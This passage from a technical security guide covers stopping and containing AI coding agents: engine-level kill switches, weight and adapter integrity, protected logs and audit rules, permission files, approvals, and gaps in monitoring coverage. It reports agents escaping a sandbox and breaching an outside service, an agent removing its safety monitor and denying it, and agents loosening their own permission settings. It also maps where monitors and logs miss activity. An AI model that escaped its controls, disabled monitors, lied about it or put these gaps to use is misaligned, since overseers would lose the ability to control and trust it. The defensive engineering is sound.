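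The total delay was the time taken to detect the problem, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. Detection took 12 minutes. The published times do not separate the other two stages, but OpenAI's explanation suggests that most of the remaining time was spent deciding whether the run should stop and whether software or staff should stop it. A faster mechanism would not have helped much, because even the full 35 seconds would be less than half a percent of the time between the alert and the stop.

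OpenAI had set a deadline for such decisions a month earlier, in August. Under its rules, an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If this rule applied to the September alert, the run went on for about two hours past the deadline. The rule sensibly favours stopping when there is doubt. But people have to carry it out, and they may wait if they believe the software has already stopped the run or is about to.

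Control Room deals with part of this problem. A monitor can now order a stop itself, and when an alert arrives, reviewers could immediately check a single record of whether the job has been stopped. CIOL cautions that OpenAI has not established that Control Room alone would have prevented the earlier incidents. OpenAI also hasn't released figures on how often it uses the system to end jobs, or how many of those stops are false alarms. The second figure matters because researchers who keep losing work to false alarms will push to take away the monitor's power to stop jobs.

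Researchers would accept a pause more readily than a termination, and Control Room can do both. The monitor could pause a job as soon as it raises a serious alert, and the teams could then use their 30 minutes to decide whether to resume it. A false alarm would idle the job for half an hour instead of ending it. If the alarm were real, the agent would get no new output while the teams decided.

Early detection can leave much more time than this. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack with its expanded monitoring. The new system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already knew about, so the result probably overstates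 how well the monitors would handle something unfamiliar. Still, with 30 hours available, it makes almost no difference whether a stop takes 35 seconds or none, as long as someone orders it.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

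### What keeps running after the output stops

Refusing output prevents the model from choosing new actions, but it does not undo or interrupt the actions it has already chosen. A script that the model wrote earlier may still be running on one of the cloud machines. If the engine's last reply contained five tool calls and the harness has completed two, the harness will carry out the other three without further model output.

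Other systems may also hold pending work from the agent, such as a scheduled job, queued messages, or a code change that deploys automatically once it passes its tests. None of this work needs further model output to proceed, and some of it doesn't need the harness either. Operators have to cancel it in those systems, which is practical only if the harness has recorded what it submitted and where.

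A harness often holds access tokens, which are temporary digital passes to services such as a code repository or a cloud account, and its scripts can keep using them after the engine has cut off the model. Operators can revoke a token, but many services check only its signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer, so they will accept a revoked token until it expires. This is the caching trade-off with a longer lifetime. If tokens last for an hour, a script may keep its access for most of an hour after an engine with a 35-second limit has stopped responding. The time needed to contain the agent is the longest of all these delays, so operators who already have a fast stop at the engine should look at token lifetimes next.

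The controls work best together, and it makes sense to refuse output first, because one order affects every machine at once and prevents the model from working around the later measures. Operators can then freeze the control groups they know about before revoking credentials and clearing queues. They should also check that the stop has taken effect. The time of the last response any engine generated for the job is better evidence than Control Room's record that the job has stopped, which shows only that engines should now be refusing it.

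An abrupt refusal can itself cause damage, for instance by leaving a database half converted to a new format. To prepare for this, the harness's developers can write ordinary code that detects the refusal and finishes or reverses the current step without the model. This clean-up code should be short, fixed in advance and impossible for the agent to edit, because it runs after the operators have ordered everything to stop.

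### Stopping an agent that uses a rented model

OpenAI can enforce a stop at the engine because it runs the engines. Most companies that use agents rent their models from a provider and don't control its servers. Control Room doesn't cover them, since it applies only to OpenAI's internal research. Raj reports that the systems serving OpenAI's customers have separate mechanisms for taking down a model deployment. Doing so would affect everyone who uses the deployment, so it is far too broad for a payments company that wants to stop one coding agent.

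Other technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, have developed kill switches and related controls this year, according to The Indian Express. A customer can also set up a control without the provider's help by using a gateway, a server through which all of its agents' requests to the model must pass. The gateway holds the secret key that the provider requires with each request, while each agent has only an identifier that the gateway recognises. To stop an agent, an operator tells the gateway to refuse that agent's identifier. The gateway can also close the connection while a response is arriving, so the agent does not receive the rest.

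A gateway is easier to bypass than a check inside the engine. The provider's engine will answer any request that carries a valid key, whether or not it came through the gateway. An agent can get around the stop if a developer gives it a personal key or installs a freely available model on the same machine. The company needs to block direct network connections to model providers and keep its own keys off the machines where agents run. If a key leaks, the provider can cancel it, but this will stop every agent that shares the key. Giving each agent its own key limits the effect to that agent.

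Unlike a check at the engine, a gateway can also cut off an agent's access to outside services. If the agent's tool calls to those services pass through the gateway, it can hold the credentials for them and refuse the calls when an operator stops the agent. A script left running on a cloud machine would lose access to the code repository at the same time as the model's output stopped, and the operator would have no access tokens to track down. However, the gateway becomes more valuable to an attacker because it holds the credentials for every service the agents use, and a fault in it would interrupt all the agents.

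## Protecting model weights and the agent's own code

The stop service and the gateway control whether the coding agent runs, but not which model it runs. If someone replaces the model's weights, the agent may behave quite differently while every account, permission and stop control stays the same. The access matrix lets only the training service write weights, and only for approved runs. No single mechanism can enforce that rule, because the weights are stored on disk and copied into the inference engine's memory, and some engines accept new weights over the network. Add-on files, stored instructions and harness changes can also alter the agent's behaviour without changing the weights.

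An integrity check shows that a file is the one somebody approved. Confirming that the approver was entitled to approve it takes a separate authorization check. Most tools for protecting weights check integrity, and they do it very well. But operators need both checks, because a training run that nobody approved can still produce an intact file.

### Weights on disk

If the company runs its own inference engine, the engine's account needs permission to read the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model's weights), but only the account that installs new models needs permission to write to it. The directory containing the checkpoint needs the same protection, because on Linux a process that can write to a directory can usually delete a file there and put another in its place, even if it cannot write to the file itself.

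A read-only mount blocks all writes to a storage volume through that path, including mistaken writes by the installing account. However, an administrator can remount the volume as writable, and a read-only mount on the engine's machine does not stop another machine with write access from changing the same network storage.

Linux can also detect changes to a file, whoever made them. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. Two Linux features, fs-verity for single files and dm-verity for whole volumes, arrange hashes in a tree. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page recommends a setup in which the kernel divides the file into 4 KB blocks and computes a 32-byte hash of each. The kernel then packs the hashes into new blocks of 128 and hashes those blocks, repeating this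 until one block remains. The hash of that last block, called the root hash, depends on every byte of the file. The table shows the tree for the 1 TB checkpoint, treated as a single file.

| Level | 4 KB blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 244,140,625 | 1 TB |
| Hashes of the checkpoint's blocks | 1,907,349 | 7.8 GB |
| Second level of hashes | 14,902 | 61 MB |
| Third level of hashes | 117 | 479 KB |
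| Top block | 1 | 4 KB |

The four levels of hashes add less than 1% to the storage. To check one block of the checkpoint, the kernel hashes it, compares the result with the stored hash, and then checks the block that holds the stored hash in the same way, and so on up to the root. This takes at most five hashes. The kernel keeps track of the hash blocks it has already checked, so when a program reads the file in order, 127 of every 128 blocks usually need only one hash each.

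An ordinary hash of the whole file would detect the same changes, but the program that launches the engine would have to read the entire checkpoint once to compute the hash and again to load it. *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), an engineering report from the research organisation LMSYS, gives a loading time of about 495 seconds for Ling-2.6-1T. At one byte for each of its roughly one trillion parameters, that model is about the size of the one in this example, so a second read could add minutes to every start. Someone could also alter the file between the check and the load. With a hash tree, the kernel checks the same bytes it gives to the engine, and any attempt to read altered data fails.

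A hash tree shows only that a file matches its root hash. Someone who can replace the file can also build a new tree for the replacement, so a trusted program has to compare the file's digest (a hash that covers the root hash and the file's size) with an approved value. With fs-verity, the kernel can supply this digest immediately, however large the file is.

Although fs-verity makes a file's contents read-only, a process with write access to the directory can still rename or delete the file. The launcher should therefore open the file once, check its digest, and load the weights from that same open file. Copying a file does not copy its Merkle tree, so a checkpoint copied to a second machine has no protection until someone enables fs-verity on it there. The kernel can require a valid signature on each protected file, but it does not prevent an attacker from swapping one signed file for another,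 such as an old model that the operators withdrew because it was unsafe. The launcher also needs to check that the file is the current version.

dm-verity detects swapped files because its hash tree covers the whole volume, including the directories. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity*, the root hash must come from a trusted source, such as a verified boot sequence, and the kernel can check a signature on it. Each new model needs a new volume, which is reasonable for a machine that serves the same model for months. Two optional settings weaken the protection. One logs corrupted blocks but still lets programs read them, and the other checks each block only the first time a program reads it, so it misses later tampering.

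### The copy in memory

Both features check data as it is read from disk. An engine typically reads the checkpoint once, at startup, and then answers requests from the copy in memory for days or weeks. If someone changes that copy, the file on disk remains intact and every later check of the file still passes.

Linux allows debuggers to read and write the memory of other processes, but the permission rule, given in the manual page *ptrace(2)*, is stricter than the one for signals. The caller's user ID must match the target's real, effective and saved user IDs, and the group IDs must match as well, unless the caller holds the CAP_SYS_PTRACE privilege. Giving the engine its own account therefore prevents most other processes from reading or changing its memory.

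The rule gives little protection to processes that share an account. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* gives the example of an attacker who takes over a user's chat program and goes on to extract credentials from the same user's browser. Yama, an optional part of the kernel, restricts debugging further and has four settings:

| Setting | Who may change another process's memory |
|---|---|
| 0 | any process that passes the ordinary rule |
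| 1 (default) | a process's ancestors, any debugger it has named, and holders of CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
| 2 | holders of CAP_SYS_PTRACE only |
| 3 | nobody, and the setting cannot be changed back |

Setting 1 suits a laptop used for development, because developers can still debug the programs they start. It also lets any program that launches an engine rewrite that engine's memory. A machine that only serves a model has little need for a debugger, so setting 3 has almost no drawback there.

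User namespaces undermine settings 1 and 2. A process outside a namespace has full privileges over the processes inside if it runs under the account that created the namespace. Some container tools create user namespaces to avoid running as the administrator. An operator who isolates the engine this way may unintentionally expose its memory to every other program running under the same account.

None of these restrictions applies to code inside the engine's own process, which can write to the process's memory directly. Engines load a lot of outside code. The *Security* guide for vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, warns that plug-ins that add network commands can reach the engine's internals, and that operators must treat them as trusted code. vLLM loads these plug-ins only if the operator names them, but by default it loads every installed plug-in of several other kinds. Installing a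 package on the engine's machine can therefore be enough to add new code to the process that holds the weights.

The working copy of the weights is normally in the memory of GPUs, the processors that do most of the model's arithmetic, and separate processes can share this memory. In the LMSYS design, one long-running process holds the weights in GPU memory, and each new engine process connects to them instead of loading its own copy. This cut the loading time for Ling-2.6-1T from 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds. Yama restricts debugging calls, so it doesn't protect memory that processes share through the GPU's driver. Hostile code in one engine could change the weights for all of them unless the engines have read-only access. Restarting an engine normally removes any change in memory by reloading the approved file, but in this design operators also have to restart the long-running process.

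Checking the weights in GPU memory against the approved file is difficult because engines often convert them to other number formats or layouts while loading. The bytes in memory then no longer match the file, so operators would need separate hashes for the converted weights. *Runtime conventional security threats*, part of a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, suggests a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the hardware isolates from other software on the machine. Such hardware can often supply attestation as well, but it does not protect against a hostile plug-in that the operator loads inside the isolated area.

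### Replacing weights over the network

Some engines accept new weights while they run because reinforcement learning requires it. The model attempts many tasks, the training service adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the engine needs the new weights for the next round. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares ways to deliver them. Sending the weights through disk takes several minutes, broadcasting them over the network takes about 50 seconds, and writing them directly into the engine's memory takes about 7 seconds. The two faster methods do not use files, so file permissions and hash trees do not apply to them.

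These commands are a modification interface, and engines differ in how well they protect it. An operator can set a key that callers must present to vLLM, but the security guide lists commands that replace weights or pause generation among those that need no key. An operator who sees the engine reject ordinary requests without the key could easily assume that the whole server is protected. The guide recommends a proxy in front of the engine that passes on only the operations the operator has listed. Such a proxy also helps when the key check fails. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a critical flaw that let callers use vLLM without the configured key until version 0.22.0 fixed it.

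SGLang, another open-source engine, accepts weight updates only with a separate administrator's key and refuses them if the operator hasn't set one. SGLang's *RL Admin Control* describes another server from the same project that leaves these commands open until someone sets a key, to stay compatible with older software. Operators should therefore test their own server by sending a harmless administrative request without a key and confirming that the server refuses it.

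SGLang's administrator key can also be used to pause and resume the engine. A stop service that holds this key to pause the engine can therefore also replace the model, which the access matrix forbids. A proxy can prevent this by holding the key and offering the stop service only the pause command. For an engine that serves a deployed agent, the simplest policy is to block all live weight updates and install a new model by restarting from an approved file. Training can use engines on other machines.

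The server can also record a version label for its weights and report which version produced each part of a response. This helps an investigator find when a model's behaviour changed. But the caller supplies the label, so it does not prove which weights were loaded. The free-text reason on a shutdown lock has the same weakness.

A company that rents its model cannot access the weights directly, but many providers sell fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads example conversations and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. To switch the agent to a fine-tuned model, someone has to submit a training job and then edit the harness's settings to use the new model's name. If the harness's key to the provider covers training as well as inference, an agent that follows an injected instruction and can reach the key could start a training job. The company should give the harness's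 gateway a key limited to inference, if the provider offers one, and reserve the training key for the training service. If the provider doesn't offer limited keys, the gateway can refuse to forward fine-tuning requests.

Anyone who can edit the training examples can influence the weights without write access to them. If the company fine-tunes its model on transcripts of the agent's past work, the agent's output helps shape the next version, and so does any text that outsiders planted in material the agent read. Operators should freeze the set of examples before they approve a training run and record the set's hash with the approval.

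### Signing and promotion

A digital signature links a file to the holder of a secret key. The publisher signs the file with that key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Position* (2025), a conference paper on the supply of open models, argues that publishers should sign their models because attackers could replace a model with a malicious one and have already exploited some weaknesses in the supply chain.

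*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list. The list includes the model's configuration and its tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. Someone who altered the tokenizer could change what the model receives, and a check of the weights alone would not detect it.

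Anyone can make a valid signature with their own key, so the checker has to know whose signature to expect. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, recommends that an organisation first check the signer against its deployment policy and then check the files, ideally just before loading them into memory. It also recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication. Fine-tuning or converting a model produces new files, which need a new signature. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

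If a signing key leaks, a thief can use it to sign malicious files. Sigstore, a service that the OMS format supports, reduces this risk by issuing certificates that expire quickly. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a program that implements the format, Sigstore also records each signature in a public log that nobody can rewrite. A company that watches the log can notice signatures that someone else made in its name.

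CoSAI distinguishes a claim about a file's contents from a claim about its origin, such as which training process and data produced it. The training service is well placed to sign both, but its signature does not show that anyone has approved the model for use. If the engine accepted that signature alone, the model from every completed run would be eligible for release, including those from failed experiments and runs an attacker started.

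A separate promotion step closes this gap. The training service signs each checkpoint and writes it to a staging area that the production engine cannot read. Operators test the checkpoint, then approve it by its hash rather than its file name, which could later refer to a different file. A small promotion service checks the training signature and the approval, copies the files to the production store, and signs the list of files with a key that the training service doesn't have. The engine's launcher loads a checkpoint only if its file list has this second signature and the operators have marked that version as current.

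An attacker who takes over the training service can then produce a harmful model but cannot deploy it without getting it past the tests and the operators. The tests may still miss something, and a signature adds no evidence that the model is safe. Operators need a quick way to return to an earlier model if a new one misbehaves. They can keep the previous version in the production store and mark it as current when they need it, with the same approvals as any other release.

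Companies have tended to worry more about theft of weights than about changes to them. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes requiring multi-party approval for access to weight storage and making that access expire, mainly to prevent theft of unreleased models. Temporary access also suits the account that installs new models, which needs write permission only for the few minutes of each release.

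### Adapters

An adapter is a small file that changes a model's behaviour without changing the model's own files. The commonest kind uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, W, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. The adapter contains two thin matrices, B with 8,192 rows and 64 columns, and A with 64 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold about 1 million numbers, 1.6% of the size of W. The engine then computes with

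W + BA

instead of W. The product BA is as large as W, so the adapter can adjust every weight in the matrix, although only in patterns that the two thin matrices can express. The checkpoint that contains W stays the same, so its hash tree and signature still verify.

Adapters also reach the engine by different routes from the base model. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, a guide to its Dynamo serving software, explains that Dynamo can load an adapter from a local file, cloud storage or a public hub without restarting, and then keeps a cached copy. The cache needs the same file permissions as the production store. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) argues that companies neither scan nor sign adapters before using them, though they would scan a program or sign a container image. The claim is sweeping, and Red Hat sells a model-serving platform, but the oversight is easy to make because an adapter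 looks like a harmless data file.

The OMS format can cover adapters as well as full models. The promotion service should sign the base model and the adapter as a pair, because the adapter can have a different effect on another base model and the operators tested only this combination.

vLLM disables runtime adapter loading by default, and its documentation warns against using it in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. When an operator enables it, the key that authorizes ordinary requests also authorizes loading an adapter, so the harness could modify its own model. A deployed agent rarely needs this, because the engine can load the approved adapters when it starts. Requests select a loaded adapter by giving its name in place of the model's name. The gateway should set that name, because otherwise a one-word change in the harness's settings could switch the agent to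 a different adapter.

### Harness code and stored instructions

The harness's code can change as a side effect of ordinary work. Suppose the payments test fails because a library is missing, and the tool process installs it. If the harness uses the same set of libraries, the installation may replace one it depends on. The next time the harness starts, it will run the new code with its own permissions. Giving the tool process a separate set of libraries prevents this. A deployment account should own the harness's files, and the harness's account should be able to read them but not write them. fs-verity was designed mainly for programs that a package manager installs, but it also suits the harness. The launcher can check each file's digest and start the harness only if all of the digests are in the approved release.

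A developer may also ask the coding agent to work on the harness's source code. If the company's systems automatically build, sign and install every change merged into the main branch, an agent that can merge its own changes can modify itself. The resulting program would have a valid signature and pass every integrity check, so the main safeguard is the decision to merge. OpenAI's 2024 account describes multi-party approval for merging code into its deployment branch. The build system's instructions need at least as much protection, because an agent that can edit them may be able to get its own version of the harness signed.

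Much of an agent's behaviour also depends on text that the harness adds to the model's input, including standing instructions, project notes and memories from earlier tasks. An attacker can therefore change how an agent behaves without altering any weights or code. OWASP gives the example of customer-service agents that share a store of product knowledge. An attacker submits a support request containing an invented returns policy, one agent saves a summary, and other agents repeat the policy to customers until someone finds and deletes the entry.

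The company can protect standing instructions the way it protects code, by signing them, making the files read-only and reviewing every change. These controls don't suit memory, because the agent needs to write to it. A hash can show that an entry has not changed since the agent wrote it, but not whether an injected instruction led the agent to write it. OWASP recommends recording which agent or session wrote each entry and when, limiting which agents can read or write each part of the store, and keeping an append-only log so that operators can reconstruct its earlier contents. It concedes that legitimate updates are difficult to tell from malicious ones at scale.

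For many tasks, it is safer for the agent to start with an empty memory, because a planted entry then lasts only until the task ends. An agent that repairs a payments test seldom needs to remember the previous repair. If developers want the agent to keep lasting notes, they can store them in the code repository, where the agent can propose changes but a person has to approve them before the next task uses them.

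## Protecting logs, monitors, approvals and permission settings

Separate accounts and signal rules can stop the coding agent from killing its monitor, but a running monitor may still lack useful information. If the harness can leave a deletion out of the log, the monitor receives only a record of routine test repairs. If the harness can add the deletion command to its list of permitted actions, the deletion appears in the log, but the monitor has no rule against it. If the agent can click "Approve" itself, the record falsely shows that a person approved the action.

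Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat the systems that record and display an agent's actions as security-critical. He notes that models in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning traces, which made their misbehaviour much easier to notice. Operators can't count on that continuing. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

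### Logs

An administrator can make a Linux log file append-only by setting a flag on it. Programs may then add text at the end but may not overwrite, shorten, rename or delete the file, even if they own it. Only a process with the privilege CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE can remove the flag. An agent that tried to delete the log to free disk space would get an error.

The flag protects entries already in the file, but it doesn't ensure that the harness records every event or that the entries are true. It also interferes with log rotation, in which a program renames a full log and starts a new one. A privileged program has to clear the flag briefly to rotate the log, and the harness should not be able to start that program. The log also needs its own storage volume, because a tool process that fills a shared disk prevents any further entries.

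To catch omissions from the harness's log, operators need a record that the harness doesn't write, such as the one kept by the Linux audit system. The kernel compares system calls with a list of rules, such as "record every program that the tool process's account starts", and sends matching events to a service that saves them. If the kernel recorded four commands and the harness logged three, the monitor can raise an alarm. However, the kernel's record contains less information about what a program did and why. It might show that a Python program started and connected to the database, but not that the program deleted 10,000 rows or which model output led to it.

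The manual page *capabilities(7)* lists separate Linux privileges for controlling auditing, reading audit records and writing them. CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL lets a process switch auditing off or change its rules, and no part of the agent needs it. CAP_AUDIT_READ gives access to a live feed of the records, which suits the monitor but could show a hostile harness which actions the rules miss. CAP_AUDIT_WRITE lets a process add records. Docker grants it to containers by default, so operators should remove it from the tool process's container. The kernel attaches the sender's process and user IDs to these records, which helps investigators recognise false ones, but a flood of false records can still hide the real events.

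An administrator can also lock the audit rules. According to Ubuntu's manual for auditctl, the program that configures auditing, setting the "enabled" flag to 2 prevents further changes. Tenable's *4.1.3.41 Ensure the audit configuration is immutable*, a security checklist item, explains that the lock lasts until the machine restarts. An intruder therefore cannot change the rules, do something forbidden and restore them. The checklist assumes that users would notice a restart and administrators could then investigate. That is reasonable for a shared server but doubtful for a cloud machine that restarts automatically several times a week. The machine also loads the rules from files at startup, so anyone who can edit those files can choose the rules that apply after the next restart. An alarm on every restart and a comparison of the loaded rules with an approved copy would address both weaknesses.

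The kernel can remove some rules even while the lock is on. Red Hat's *Why are audit watch rules removed when the immutable flag is set?* shows a machine where this happened to two file-watch rules. The kernel drops such a rule when, for example, someone moves or unmounts the directory containing the watched file. It records the removal, so the monitor should treat that record as an alarm. Watched files should also be kept in directories that only an administrator can move or unmount.

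Records can also get lost when the machine is busy. The kernel holds them in a buffer until the audit service saves them, and an older manual page, *auditctl(8)*, gives a default size of 64 records. If a large software build generates 2,000 records per second and the service stalls, a buffer of that size fills in about 0.03 seconds. The kernel can make programs wait for space, by default for up to 60 seconds. If the buffer is still full after that, the kernel ignores the loss, reports it or halts the machine, depending on its failure setting. Halting is the fail-closed choice, but it lets any tool process that generates enough records stop the machine, including the monitor. For a coding agent, a much larger buffer and an alarm on the kernel's count of lost records are usually better.

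All these records are still on the agent's machine, where someone may gain administrator access. Forwarding sends each record to a second machine as soon as the first produces it. If the agent's machine can only add records there, an intruder who takes it over cannot erase records already sent. The intruder can still stop the forwarding or send false records. To detect a stoppage, the agent's machine should send a short message every minute or so, and the second machine should raise an alarm when one fails to arrive. Kernel audit events also carry serial numbers, so a gap in the sequence may reveal missing records. The second machine's administrator can still rewrite the records, but a signed transparency log would make such changes detectable.

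A complete log can mislead its readers, because much of its text comes from the model or from files the model has read. Rein recommends treating transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input. A log viewer should make unusual characters visible instead of interpreting them as formatting or commands. If the monitor is an AI model, an instruction planted in a code comment may reach it through the log, so the monitor should have few powers beyond raising alarms and requesting a stop.

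### Permission settings

Most coding agents read a settings file that lists which actions they may take without asking, which need a person's approval and which they must refuse. An agent that can write to this file can give itself permission to do anything the harness can do. This can happen without a hostile aim, since a model might respond to a developer's complaint about constant interruptions by editing the file to allow every command. Some settings files also name programs that the harness runs automatically, so an agent that can edit the file may also be able to run code with the harness's permissions.

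The permission settings file is hard to protect because the harness often legitimately needs to change it. When a developer answers a request with "always allow", the harness saves that answer as a new rule. If the tool process runs under the same account, it can write to the file too. Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in all four of the general-purpose agents they tested. The agents checked file access with the same privileges they used to process untrusted input, so anyone who takes control of the input processing can also bypass the check.

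A sandbox can block writes to an agent's settings file while leaving the rest of the project writable. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this by default for the directory that holds a project's Codex settings. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, administrators can install a managed settings file in a system directory. This file takes precedence over the user's and the project's settings files, so they can't override its prohibitions. The user and project files can still permit actions that the managed file doesn't mention, unless the administrator turns on a setting that makes the managed rules the only ones. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, that could let injected instructions loosen the assistant's own approval settings.

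If the harness reads settings from several locations, the sandbox has to block writes to all of them, including those that are empty when it starts, because a tool process might create a settings file there. Downloaded source code can also contain settings. The harness should ignore permissions in a new project until a developer has read and approved them, and it should require approval again if they change.

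A rule may also permit more than its wording suggests. Suppose the settings allow the command `make test` without approval. This command runs the instructions in the project's Makefile, which the agent can edit, so the agent can run any command without changing the settings. Developers can still allow `make test` without approval if they run it only inside the tool process's sandbox, which limits its permissions whatever the Makefile contains.

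The monitor's settings include its instructions, its alarm threshold and the list of agents it watches. They belong under an account that neither the harness nor the tool process can use, and every change should produce a log entry and an alert. Otherwise someone could raise the threshold until the alarms stopped, and the monitor would still appear to be working normally.

### Approvals

An approval is useful only if it comes from a person. Some agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. If the harness displays an "Approve" button on the same screen, the agent can click it. The model may do this without recognizing the approval window as a safeguard, since closing pop-up windows is part of routine computer use.

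A trusted path is a channel that lets the operating system distinguish a person's input from input generated by software, and assures the person that the window asking for approval is genuine. Windows reserves the key combination Ctrl+Alt+Delete for this purpose, and ordinary programs cannot intercept or imitate it. By default, Windows also shows requests for administrator rights on a separate "secure desktop" where ordinary programs cannot click, so an agent that controls the normal desktop cannot access the prompt.

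On Linux desktops that use X11, the older display system, any program connected to the screen can usually read keystrokes meant for other programs and send false ones. Wayland, its replacement, prevents this by default. But a program with access to the kernel's virtual input device can create a virtual keyboard that the desktop treats as real, and some automation tools depend on that access. Even if it looks official, an approval window on such a desktop has no trusted path.

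Rejecting all input from software would also block people who use voice control or a remote connection, because software produces their clicks. For agents, it is often simpler to ask for approval on a separate device, such as the operator's phone or a security key that needs a physical touch. This separation fails if the phone's notifications also appear on the computer the agent controls, or if that computer's browser is logged in to the approval page.

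Even a real touch from a real person doesn't show what the person agreed to. An operator might approve a database change on a test system, and the harness might then run it on the live one. Binding the approval to a hash of the exact action prevents this substitution. An approval service outside the agent's control receives the proposed action a, adds a random number n and an expiry time t, and computes

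h = H(a, n, t)

where H is the hash function. It shows the operator the action from the same data it hashed, and the operator's device signs h. Before acting, a separate program called the executor computes the hash again from the action it is about to carry out. It refuses if the signature doesn't match, if the time has passed or if someone has already used n. The harness cannot reuse yesterday's approval or attach it to a different command. European payment rules have applied a similar idea since 2019, requiring the code that confirms most online payments to be specific to the amount and the payee.

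The protection depends on what the action's description includes:

| What the hash covers | Change it detects | Change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Command and its arguments | a different command or target | an edit to the script that the command runs |
| The script's contents as well | an edit to the script | a new version of a library the script uses |
| Libraries and settings as well | a replaced library or setting | new data in the database |

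The executor should run a private copy of the files it hashed, so that later edits have no effect. The more an approval covers, the more often a harmless change, such as a library update, will invalidate it and force the operator to repeat it. Someone who sees fifty requests a day will stop reading them, so exact approvals are best reserved for a few serious actions, such as changing live data or editing the agent's permissions. Requiring a second approver helps only if both people read the request.

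The approval service also needs to display the action faithfully. If it shortens a long command, the operator may sign it without seeing how it ends. The harness's summary can help explain the action, but the service should present it as a claim by the agent, separate from the data that the hash covers.

### Activity that never reaches the monitor

A monitor can miss an agent whose activity nobody sends to it, even if the monitor's logs are perfect and its settings are locked. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an attempt to measure this gap. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misbehaviour. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions, and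 they interviewed about a dozen staff. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, though OpenAI was already changing it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that roughly 75% to 94% of certain internal agent traffic at OpenAI was eligible for monitoring. The estimate covers traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Responses API, a standard interface for requesting model output. "Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor, but software errors or an overloaded monitor that dropped work could still prevent a review. The estimate implies that OpenAI had no arrangement to monitor between 6% and 25% of this traffic, though METR attached substantial uncertainty to both ends of the range. The estimate excludes agents that used OpenAI's internal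 research inference service, because METR could not determine how much traffic that service carried.

For internal Codex agents, the eligible share was much higher, at 99.2%. But the monitor did not review compaction events, in which an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. METR estimated that this left on the order of 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. Together, these figures suggest that about 89% of Codex traffic reached the monitor in those months, though this is a rough estimate because OpenAI had not logged the data needed for a precise count. In March, according to IT Brief UK, the company said that less than 0.1% of its coding traffic fell outside its monitoring. The definitions and dates may differ, but a company can evidently overestimate its monitoring coverage.

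Another gap was that the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so a task that lasted all night could finish before anyone reviewed its first step. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* reports that the evaluators recommended checks after a set number of minutes or messages, confirmation that the checks happen, and stronger isolation between the agents and the monitor.

According to Bot Mutiny, information shown to the evaluators suggested that the monitor failed on less than 0.2% of requests, and with minor exceptions it received everything the agent saw. OpenAI's staff had found the compaction problem before the exercise and fixed it while the evaluators were there. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affects its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. Outsiders can check little because the public account is brief and OpenAI had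 the right to redact it, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains. METR reported in March 2026 that a three-week test of part of Anthropic's agent monitoring had also uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

Operators can measure monitoring coverage by counting responses at the inference engine, which produces every response whether or not a monitor reviews it. If the engine numbers each job's responses and the monitor reports the number of each one it has reviewed, a missing number reveals a gap, whatever the cause. The engine could also stop generating output for any job with more than, say, 50 unreviewed responses. A broken monitor would then halt its agents, so operators would notice the fault quickly.

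## Authorization checks outside the agent's process

Suppose the payments company wants its coding agent to deploy new code to test servers but never to live ones. The harness's developers could write a function that refuses live servers and make the deployment tool call it first. Or the company could give the deployment password only to a separate service, which checks each request and carries out the permitted deployments itself. Both designs enforce the same rule, but the function works only if the harness calls it and follows its result. The harness can't bypass the separate service because it doesn't have the password.

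NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues that a control is ineffective if the agent can decline to invoke it. NVIDIA develops OpenShell, software that runs a harness inside external controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the long-standing definition of a reference monitor also requires every access to pass through the check.

### Checks inside the harness

A process's memory is protected from other processes but not from code running inside it, so any library or plug-in that the harness loads could alter a permission check in the harness's process. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, conclude that an agent can always reach a control in its own process.

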